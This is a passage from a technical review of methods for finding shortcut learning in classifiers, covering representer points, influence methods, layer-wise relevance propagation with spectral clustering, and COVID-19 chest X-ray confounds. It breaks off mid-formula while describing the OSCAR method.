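| Spielberg directs | +1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | +0.8 |
| A masterpiece | +1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| It drags | −1 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The values sum to 0.3, so the network classifies a bad review as good. The training example "Spielberg directs" contributes most to this error. "A masterpiece" has a larger weight but contributes nothing, because it shares no features with the test review.

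Many networks lack this penalty on the last layer. For those, Yeh and colleagues refit the layer with the penalty, training it to reproduce the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals.

The main alternative at the time was influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test input would change if one training example counted slightly more. The estimate is $-\nabla L(x_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x_i)$, where $H$ is the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Computing with $H$ is slow, and influence functions took 267 seconds on average for one CIFAR-10 test image, while representer points took 0.1 seconds after a single refit of seven seconds.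 For more than 300 of 1,000 test images, influence functions also gave every training example a score of exactly zero. The scores depend on the gradient of the test loss, which can vanish when the network fits an input well. Influence functions may therefore fail on the confident predictions that a shortcut tends to produce.

### Antelopes mistaken for deer

The most interesting result in the 2018 paper concerns Animals with Attributes, a dataset of animal photographs. Yeh and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with over 90% test accuracy. It misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the top inhibitory examples included the same four training photographs. Each showed antelopes but was labeled as another animal, such as "zebra" or "elephant". Yeh and colleagues concluded that these labels had trained the network to suppress "antelope" when small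 antelopes appear with something larger, and suggested removing such photographs or allowing several labels per image.

This discovery about the data is useful, but it concerns ambiguous labels, not a spurious feature. The method supplied four photographs, and a person had to notice the antelopes in them. Yeh and colleagues did not retrain the network without the photographs to see whether the mistakes disappeared. The four examples can also explain only why the score for "antelope" was low, not why "deer" scored highest. As further support, Yeh and colleagues point out that the network misclassified 8 of the 863 training antelopes, 6 of them as deer. That makes the confusion systematic, but the close resemblance between antelopes and deer could also explain it.

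Yeh and colleagues came closer to detecting spurious features when they split heatmaps by training example. The output is a sum over training examples, so its gradient is too, and each example gets its own heatmap on the test image. For a photograph of a moose, training examples that clearly showed the animal's body produced heatmaps concentrated on the moose, while an example with more scenery produced one that spread into the background. This could show which training examples led a network to use a background, but they judged the heatmaps by eye, on one moose and one zebra, and did not change the backgrounds.

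There is even less evidence from text. Yeh and colleagues trained a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews, where it reached 87.5% accuracy, and examined one review that it had classified as negative. The top excitatory example was another negative review. The top inhibitory example was a favourable review containing negative language that belonged to a character in the film. Both examples make sense as influences for and against the negative prediction, but they don't reveal a shortcut.

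### The same examples every time

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) found in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* that the method ranks training examples almost the same way for every input with the same predicted class. For four CIFAR-10 test images that the network put in one class, the top three training images were identical and in the same order. Such a ranking describes the class but helps little in understanding a single prediction.

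Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, divide a training example's effect into a global importance, which is the same for every test input, and a local importance, which measures the example's similarity to a particular test input. In the representer value, the weight $\alpha_i$ is the global importance and the feature similarity is the local importance. By the last layer, inputs of one class have very similar features, so the local importance hardly varies and the global importance determines the order of the training examples.

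In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) later reported the same problem with TracIn, a related method that compares the gradients of training and test examples. They applied TracIn to the last layer of a toxic comment classifier and took the training comment that ranked first for one test comment. That training comment was among the top 20 supporting or opposing examples for 39 of 40 test comments.

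All this weakens the antelope result. The same four photographs ranked highest for 12 mistakes, but they might rank highest for any antelope, so they may not be a common cause of the mistakes. Testing this would require checking whether they also rank highest for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly.

Sui and colleagues also objected to the refit. It means that the explanation describes a modified network, and the result depends on how strong a penalty the user picks. When they varied $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, the top three examples for a single image changed. Their repair does without the penalty. It starts from weights $W^*$ a small step away from the trained weights $W$, and uses the first and second derivatives of the loss there to write

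$$W \approx \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{n}\Big[W^* - H^{-1}\nabla L_i(W^*)\Big],$$

which is again a sum over training examples. The inverse matrix $H^{-1}$ keeps a few badly fitted examples from dominating every list. With this version, different images of one class got different lists, and the lists stayed the same when the size of the small step varied twentyfold. In a search for labels that Sui and colleagues had flipped on purpose, the gain was modest. After checking 40% of the images, the new method had found about 60 more wrong labels than the old one.

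### From an influential example to a feature

Even a stable list of training examples specific to one test input consists of whole photographs or reviews, each of which shares many features with that input. To conclude that the model relies on a particular feature, someone has to spot one that the examples share, guess that the model responds to it, and then run a counterfactual test.

In one example from Sui and colleagues, a favourable IMDB review began with the word "This", and the top three training examples from their method were also favourable reviews that began with "This". They took the match as a hint that the network had learned to associate that opening with praise, but they did not rewrite the opening to check. Their other examples give some reason for doubt. For a favourable review that began with "I", the method returned three favourable reviews with the same opening, and for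 an unfavourable review that began with "I", it returned three unfavourable ones that began with "I" or "I'm". The network may well treat reviews with similar openings as similar, but the opening "I" cannot determine the label.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, did carry out the test. They trained the language model BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that the training examples behind its mistakes often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" They then reworded the test questions of that form. Asking whether X and Y are the same should have changed no answers, but it changed 10%. Asking whether X is different from Y should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23%. The model clearly did not follow the meaning of the question. It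 is less clear that the form of the question was a shortcut, since the form is not associated with either answer in the data, and a model that handles the word "different" badly would fail in the same way.

They also measured how well people infer features from examples. They planted cues in IMDB reviews, for instance by inserting one of six neutral adjectives into favourable reviews only. Nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing then tried to identify the cues from explanations of ten misclassified reviews, and could also test the model on their own texts.

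| Explanation | Cues identified | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Scores for the words of the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with their important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

When given whole training reviews, the students mostly gave up early. The study is small, and since every cue was a single word, it favoured methods that highlight words. But 3.7% is a very poor result for trained people who had been told there was a cue to find. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a blinded study of the harder case, in which users do not know what to look for.

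### Which word, and which part of the picture

The third row of the table is training feature attribution, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues introduced for text. It finds the influential training examples and then scores the words inside them, for instance by taking the gradient of an example's influence with respect to each word. They tested it on IMDB reviews in which the writer gives a rating out of ten. Changing these ratings, for instance from 1 to 9, reversed 34% of their BERT classifier's predictions, which shows that the classifier relied on them. Integrated gradients on the test review placed a rating among the top five words for 78% of reviews. For the six combinations of example-finding and word-scoring methods they tried, the figure ranged from 48% to 99%.

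On a dataset of abusive tweets, the same approach identified "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". Hiding an exclamation mark changed 7.6% of the predictions and hiding "white" changed 33.3%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The exclamation mark is a good candidate for a spurious feature, but "white" is less clear because "white trash" is an insult.

Yeh and colleagues found a more direct way to get word scores in their 2022 paper. They moved TracIn from the last layer to the first, where a language model keeps a separate list of numbers, an embedding, for each word. A training text only affects the embeddings of words it contains, so the influence of a training text $x$ on a test text $x'$ is a sum over the words they share:

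$$-\sum_{w \,\in\, x \cap x'} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \Theta_w}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L(x')}{\partial \Theta_w},$$

where $\Theta_w$ is the embedding of word $w$. The markers that begin and end every text count as shared words, so two texts with no ordinary words in common can still influence each other. The gradients also pass through all the later layers, so a word's score depends on its context.

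In one example, a training comment that contains both "lazy" and "end it" is labeled "non-toxic", and it pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer on two toxic test comments. One of these calls somebody too lazy to remember anything, and "lazy" accounts for −7.6 of the total influence of −9.2. The other advises the reader to end their life, and "end" accounts for −3.12 of −3.45. A list of influential examples would have shown the same training comment in both cases, but not that different words were responsible.

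To check the scores, Yeh and colleagues deleted influential examples and retrained the model. On the toxic-comment data, they removed between 10 and 100 opposing examples for each of 40 test comments, and the output for the correct class rose by 0.149 on average, compared with 0.021 when they chose the examples by representer points. They also tried to fix 40 borderline mistakes by blanking the most harmful word in each of 200 training comments. This fixed a mistake 70% of the time. Retraining without any changes fixed 30%, and influence functions on the last layer did no better.

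These experiments are good evidence that particular words in certain training texts caused particular mistakes. However, Yeh and colleagues chose the words by their influence and did not consider whether the words were legitimate evidence of toxicity. Calling someone lazy is often an insult, so a classifier may be right to respond to the word.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute Yeh and colleagues' choice of the first layer. They added wrong labels to eight language datasets, removed the 30% of training examples that looked most harmful, and retrained models with up to seven billion parameters. The middle layers gave better estimates of influence than the first. They also argue that the cancellation measure Yeh and colleagues used to justify the first layer is unreliable. This measure compares the size of the training examples' separate effects on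 a layer's weights with how far those weights actually move. The new experiments tested bulk data cleaning, not the explanation of single predictions. Still, they suggest a trade-off between better estimates of influence and the simple split into words, which works only for the embeddings.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, by Aziz Bacha and Thomas George, extends the idea to photographs. It measures the influence of a training image by the cosine between the gradients of the loss on that image and the loss on the test image, both taken with respect to the network's weights. It then takes the gradient of that cosine with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heatmap of the training image. The heatmap depends on the test image, so when a training photograph shows a person and a dog, it highlights the person for a test image of a person and the dog for a test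 image of a dog.

Bacha and George checked the heatmaps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. They kept only the top-scoring pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the altered image for one step. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically significant at 70%. This shows that the marked pixels matter, though a single step is a much weaker test than the full retraining in the 2022 paper.

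In the sheep and cow experiment mentioned earlier, they put a red square in the corner of the training photographs of sheep only, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, mostly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test photograph. The network had made the mistake because the square was missing, so there was no square for Grad-CAM to highlight. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the heatmaps for those images highlighted it. When Bacha and George added the square to a larger share of the training images, the network relied on it more and the heatmaps gave it more weight.

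The search started from a misclassified photograph of a sheep. This error was available only because the test photographs had no squares, whereas those in an i.i.d. test set would have had them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a suitable set of test examples the biggest caveat to their approach.

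## Horse photographs with a source tag: sorting heatmaps by machine

Someone who explains predictions one at a time has to choose which ones to look at, and can easily miss a shortcut that the model uses on only some inputs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed computing a heatmap for every photograph of a class and sorting the heatmaps with a clustering algorithm. Its best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag.

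The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images showing twenty kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, with a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises local patterns of light and dark in eight overlapping regions of the picture and passes the result to a linear classifier. The network had a much higher mean average precision (a score for ranking the right images first) overall, at 72.1% against 60.0%, but the two scored almost the same on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

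The heatmaps showed that the two models recognised horses differently. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while on some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags. Lapuschkin and four of the same co-authors had already compared the two models' heatmaps in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015).

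When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier called it a horse. These counterfactual tests show that the classifier relied on the tag, but single examples don't show how often the tag decided the answer.

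Across the whole class, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. The tag made little difference to the network, so the tagged photographs were probably not just easier. The same comparison is misleading for the wooden hurdles at riding competitions. Both models did better on photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The network's heatmaps highlighted the riders' knees and the horses, which were photographed from the front in mid-jump. Editing the hurdles out would be a more direct test.

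### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the model's score for a class and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. The part of the score that a neuron receives is its relevance. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, then

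$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\, R_j .$$

For each neuron $j$, the fractions sum to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = f(x).$$

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

In a hypothetical layer, two inputs feed two neurons. One input responds to the tag and the other to the horse's head. The model's score for "horse" is 10, of which the first neuron has received 8 and the second 2.

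| Input | Contribution to neuron 1 | Relevance from neuron 1 | Contribution to neuron 2 | Relevance from neuron 2 | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 3 | 3/4 × 8 = 6 | −1 | −1/4 × 2 = −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Head | 1 | 1/4 × 8 = 2 | 5 | 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The tag gets negative relevance from the second neuron because it lowered that neuron's activation, but the tag still gets more than half of the score overall.

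Other rules also conserve relevance but give different answers. A common variant ignores negative contributions, which gives the tag 6 and the head 4. Splitting each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs gives the tag and the head 5 each. Bach and colleagues warned that conserving relevance does not make a decomposition unique or guarantee that it is meaningful. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for their two models. For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step spread relevance evenly over all the pixels of a local patch, so its heatmaps are coarser than the network's.

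Conservation is also only approximate in practice. If the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the fractions become huge, so programmers add a small stabilising term. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that this term and the network's biases (constants that neurons add to their inputs) absorb some of the relevance.

LRP divides up the score, while a gradient measures how the score would change. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw the difference in a network that played the video game Breakout. LRP highlighted the ball, but the gradient was largest around it, where the ball's presence would have changed the score most.

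### Spectral relevance analysis

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts these heatmaps. It starts by computing a heatmap for every photograph of one class, then shrinks them all to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by adding up the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

The third step is spectral clustering, which treats the heatmaps as points in a network of neighbours. The algorithm links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. Let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, let $W$ be the matrix of these strengths, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total link strength. The clusters can be read from the eigenvalues of the matrix

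$$L = D - W .$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four heatmaps that form two separate pairs, with a link of strength 1 within each pair, have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins one heatmap from each pair, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1 (rounded). The two small values followed by a jump, called an eigengap, still indicate two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$ to compare classes of different sizes.

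In the last step, a person looks at the clusters. The eigenvalues indicated four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses. In one cluster, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it was on the source tag, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide ones in the other. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves instead of the heatmaps, they found only one main group, so sorting the pictures by appearance would not have exposed the tag.

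Researchers can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to examine first, which takes much less work than viewing thousands of heatmaps. Of the twenty classes, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier, meaning its heatmaps came closest to splitting into separate groups. "Boat" came next.

The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse case shows only that SpRAy can find it again. The aeroplane result is better evidence, because they had inspected the network's heatmaps for all twenty classes and missed the pattern. The network accepted only square inputs, so they had padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. Around an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue strips. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane photographs with relevance at the top and bottom borders.

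To test whether the network relied on the borders, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled them in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the network's "aeroplane" score the most, while sky blue lowered it much less. On photographs of other things, plain borders of a suitable colour raised the score. The network did rely on the borders, though Lapuschkin and colleagues note that it recognised aeroplanes mainly by other means.

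### What a person still has to do

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". This is true of the sorting, but a person has to look at a cluster to see that its heatmaps highlight a tag. As with any heatmap, a person also has to decide whether the feature is a legitimate cue (hurdles do suggest a horse) and run a counterfactual test.

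Looking only at the unusual clusters can also miss a shortcut that the model uses on almost every picture. The main cluster for boats was dominated by such a shortcut: the Fisher vector classifier recognised nearly all boats by the water below them, and often counted the boats themselves as evidence against "boat". The same classifier's reliance on plain sky in aeroplane photographs was also easier to see by inspecting the heatmaps closely than from the eigenvalues. A few heatmaps from every cluster, including the largest, are therefore worth checking.

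The small grids also show where the relevance lies but not what is there, so they suit a tag near the bottom of the picture or a strip along its edge. Heatmaps for a cue that appears in a different place each time would probably not form a tidy cluster. Clustering relevance scores from a deeper layer of the network could help, because neurons there often respond to a kind of object or texture wherever it appears, but these scores are harder to read.

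### Testing SpRAy on known shortcuts

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in harder conditions and compared five ways of repairing a classifier. Four of the five require first identifying which images contain the spurious feature.

They used five image datasets, each with two classes and one known spurious feature. In Squares, a set of artificial pictures, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. Two datasets use CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In one, the task is to recognise a smile and the spurious feature is the boldness of a watermark. In the other, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Camelyon17 has microscope pictures of healthy tissue and of tissue containing breast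 cancer metastases, taken from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. Follicles has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the stage correlates with size.

Delzer and Bender cut every dataset except Follicles to 1,000 images and made two versions of each. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature appeared in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. This left some combinations of class and feature with eight training images and two validation images.

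They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, from scratch on each of the nine resulting datasets. Ordinary validation accuracy hardly revealed the shortcuts. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, validation accuracy was 99.0%, but average group accuracy on the test images was only 55.3%. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and feature, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

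The four repair methods that need to know which images contain the feature are:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set in which all four combinations are equally common.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the combinations it handles worst.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the feature and removes it.
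- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses edited images instead. In the table, "best of the other four" is the highest result among those methods when they had the true labels for the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Usable SpRAy clusters? | Average group accuracy before repair | Best of the other four | CFKD |
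|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | Yes | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | Yes | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Boldness of watermark | Yes, but inaccurate | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Boldness of watermark | No | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond, symmetric | Gender | No | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
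| Blond, asymmetric | Gender | No | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Hospital's colours | In one class only | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Hospital's colours | Yes, but inaccurate | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | Size | Yes, but inaccurate | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

SpRAy worked very well only on Squares, where its clusters matched the true groups almost perfectly. On the symmetric smiling dataset, ten of the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. The corresponding cluster contained 30 faces, but only six belonged there.

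This result is surprisingly poor, given the success with the horse tag. But the horse tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the class, whereas every face had a watermark of some strength and the rare group made up only 2% of its class. Delzer and Bender conclude that clustering works when the spurious feature is simple and produces heatmaps that are similar within a group and clearly different between groups. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily cluster well, and some that looked poor did.

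Delzer and Bender also did most of the clustering by hand. Standard algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so they drew two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps and marked the clusters themselves. They tried many settings, and the choice of network layer mattered most. An intermediate layer was best for Squares, while deeper layers were usually best for the others. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced all of their clusters.

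Two of the failures are more encouraging for someone looking for unknown shortcuts. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped together images with a black bar across part of the picture, which occurred only in the healthy class. In the blond-hair dataset, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these clusters as distractions because they needed labels for hospital and gender. But the bar and the background colour could be real, unplanned shortcuts, and a counterfactual test would show whether the networks relied on them.

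Inaccurate clusters usually made the repairs worse. With SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric smiling dataset, and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is lower than before the repair. On symmetric Squares, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Delzer and Bender chose between versions of a repaired network using validation sets with as few as two images of a rare combination, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

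### Editing a photograph until the answer changes

CFKD does not use clustering. For each image, a program looks for a small, realistic edit that changes the classifier's answer, producing a counterfactual image. If changing the mouth switches the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the classifier's decision was reasonable, but if making the watermark bolder is enough, the classifier relies on the watermark. A teacher, in practice a human expert, judges whether the correct label has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

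Such an edit is a kind of counterfactual test that doesn't require the tester to name the feature beforehand. The edits need to look realistic, because tiny, noise-like changes can also reverse a network's answer without revealing what it normally relies on. Delzer and Bender therefore used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on the same biased images as the classifier. They made four counterfactuals per image, and the program steered each one away from features it had already changed.

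CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It was the only method that clearly helped on the blond-hair datasets, where SpRAy found nothing usable. Its lead on Follicles is too small to mean much because there are only about 150 test images.

The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because Bender is the first author of the papers that introduced CFKD and its image-editing program. The teacher was a second network rather than a person, and Delzer and Bender had trained it on balanced data, so the results assume a teacher that the spurious feature rarely misleads. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse the training images, while its inventors recommend using images that the classifier has not seen. More importantly for detection, the study measured how well the classifiers worked after repair, not whether a person could name the shortcut from the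 edited images.

CFKD did not help on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals but could not find the cause. Some edits changed the structure of the cells and others mainly the colour. The images looked plausible, but judging whether an edited cell was still cancerous would have required a tissue expert.

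## Chest X-rays: shortcuts that decide whether a medical model works elsewhere

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the hospital's colours correlate with cancer in Camelyon17. Many early AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had a more extreme version of this problem by accident. Their developers took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this worst-case confounding. They rebuilt a typical system to find out what it had learned.

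They built their first dataset the usual way. The positives came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They built a second dataset for comparison from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positives from several hospitals and 96,270 negatives from one hospital. They expected it to offer fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region and were published by the same research team.

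They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on each dataset and tested each trained network on both. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a random positive X-ray higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 |
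| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network's advantage over guessing fell by about half on the other dataset, from 0.49 to 0.26, and the Spanish data was no safer.

### What the heatmaps and the generated images revealed

DeGrave and colleagues computed heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They used COVID-negative training X-rays as the baselines. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that shows which side of the body is which, or arrows added to the image for publication. In one COVID-positive X-ray, the only highlighted region was the diaphragm, and in another the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners.

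A heatmap that misses the lungs could mean that the network ignores them or that the heatmap is wrong. Other researchers had found that heatmaps for medical classifiers often fail to mark the diseased area. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the classifiers rather than the heatmaps. In 100 negative X-rays, they replaced the 10% of pixels with the largest heatmap scores with pixels from an average positive image, and the output changed more than when they replaced random pixels. This supports the heatmaps as a general guide to which pixels affect the output, but does not test whether the network relies on any particular cue.

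They also trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network. One generator, $G$, turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another, $F$, did the reverse. To keep each generated image close to its original, training penalised any difference that remained after a trip through both generators:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1 ,$$

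where $x$ is a negative X-ray and $y$ a positive one. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19. They also added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and altered the brightness of the image borders.

The generators were trained on the two collections without using the classifiers, so their changes show which cues were available but not which ones the classifiers used. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on the generated images. The classifiers reliably assigned these images to the new class, so the changes must have included most of what the classifiers relied on. But the generators changed lungs, markers and borders together, so this test cannot show how much the classifiers relied on the genuine sign and how much on the spurious ones.

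The markers and arrows are easy to point to once a heatmap has highlighted them, but other cues were diffuse. The bright borders, for example, probably reflect how patients stood and whether the X-rays passed through them from front to back or from back to front. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A heatmap cannot easily show such differences because they affect the whole image.

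To test individual cues, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the negative one's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. The positive one's fell only from 99.995% to about 99%. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's probability as much, and only four raised the negative one's more. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120.

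### Why the test at other hospitals was needed

As with the horse tag, editing a few pictures doesn't show how much of the network's performance depends on a cue. A network that used both the lungs and the markers might still work well in a hospital with different markers. An ordinary test set contains the same markers as the training data, so researchers had to test the network on X-rays from other hospitals to find that much of its performance did not carry over.

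Performance can also drop at another hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two. They ruled out excessive model complexity because simpler networks did no better. The task might also have differed between the datasets, since X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with clear lungs. But when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the network trained on the Spanish data still had an AUC of only 0.74 on the other dataset. Together with the heatmaps and the edits, these results make shortcuts the best explanation.

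The same problem had appeared before the pandemic. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network trained on pooled X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, so a model could score well there just by recognising the hospital. Performance fell significantly in three of the study's five comparisons between hospitals.

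A model can also do well on another dataset while relying on a shortcut, because some spurious cues carry over. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, and these had AUCs of about 0.95 or more even on the other dataset. Whether such a cue helps a COVID-19 classifier depends on how it correlates with the disease in each dataset. In the Spanish data, 58% of positives and 5% of negatives were front-to-back images. In the other dataset, such images made up 26% of the GitHub-COVID positives and 40% of the negatives, so the Spanish pattern would mislead a network that had learned it. By contrast, the share of women was about eight percentage points lower among positives than among negatives in both datasets, so a network could use sex as a shortcut in both.

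DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from cues that carry over. Sex alone could explain little of it, because a difference of eight percentage points gives an AUC of only about 0.54.

### OSCAR: comparing where three networks look

In an interview with the Allen School (2021), his computer science school at the University of Washington, Janizek said that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only across many. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, automate the comparison across many images. Their method, OSCAR, is meant for cues that people cannot see. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain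 scan, for instance, but clinicians generally cannot. OSCAR tests whether a disease classifier looks in the same places as a network trained to predict sex. It has six steps:

1. Train two extra networks on data balanced by sex, a baseline that predicts the disease and a sex model that predicts the patient's sex.
2. Compute heatmaps for the audited network, the baseline and the sex model on every test image.
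3. Divide each image into regions, such as grid squares, and rank the regions by their average score.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
5. Use regression to remove whatever the baseline's ranking explains from the other two rankings, and correlate what is left. This is a partial correlation.
6. Draw a map of each region's contribution to the correlation.

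If $a_r$ and $s_r$ are the leftovers for region $r$ in the audited network and the sex model, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then the partial correlation over $n$ regions is

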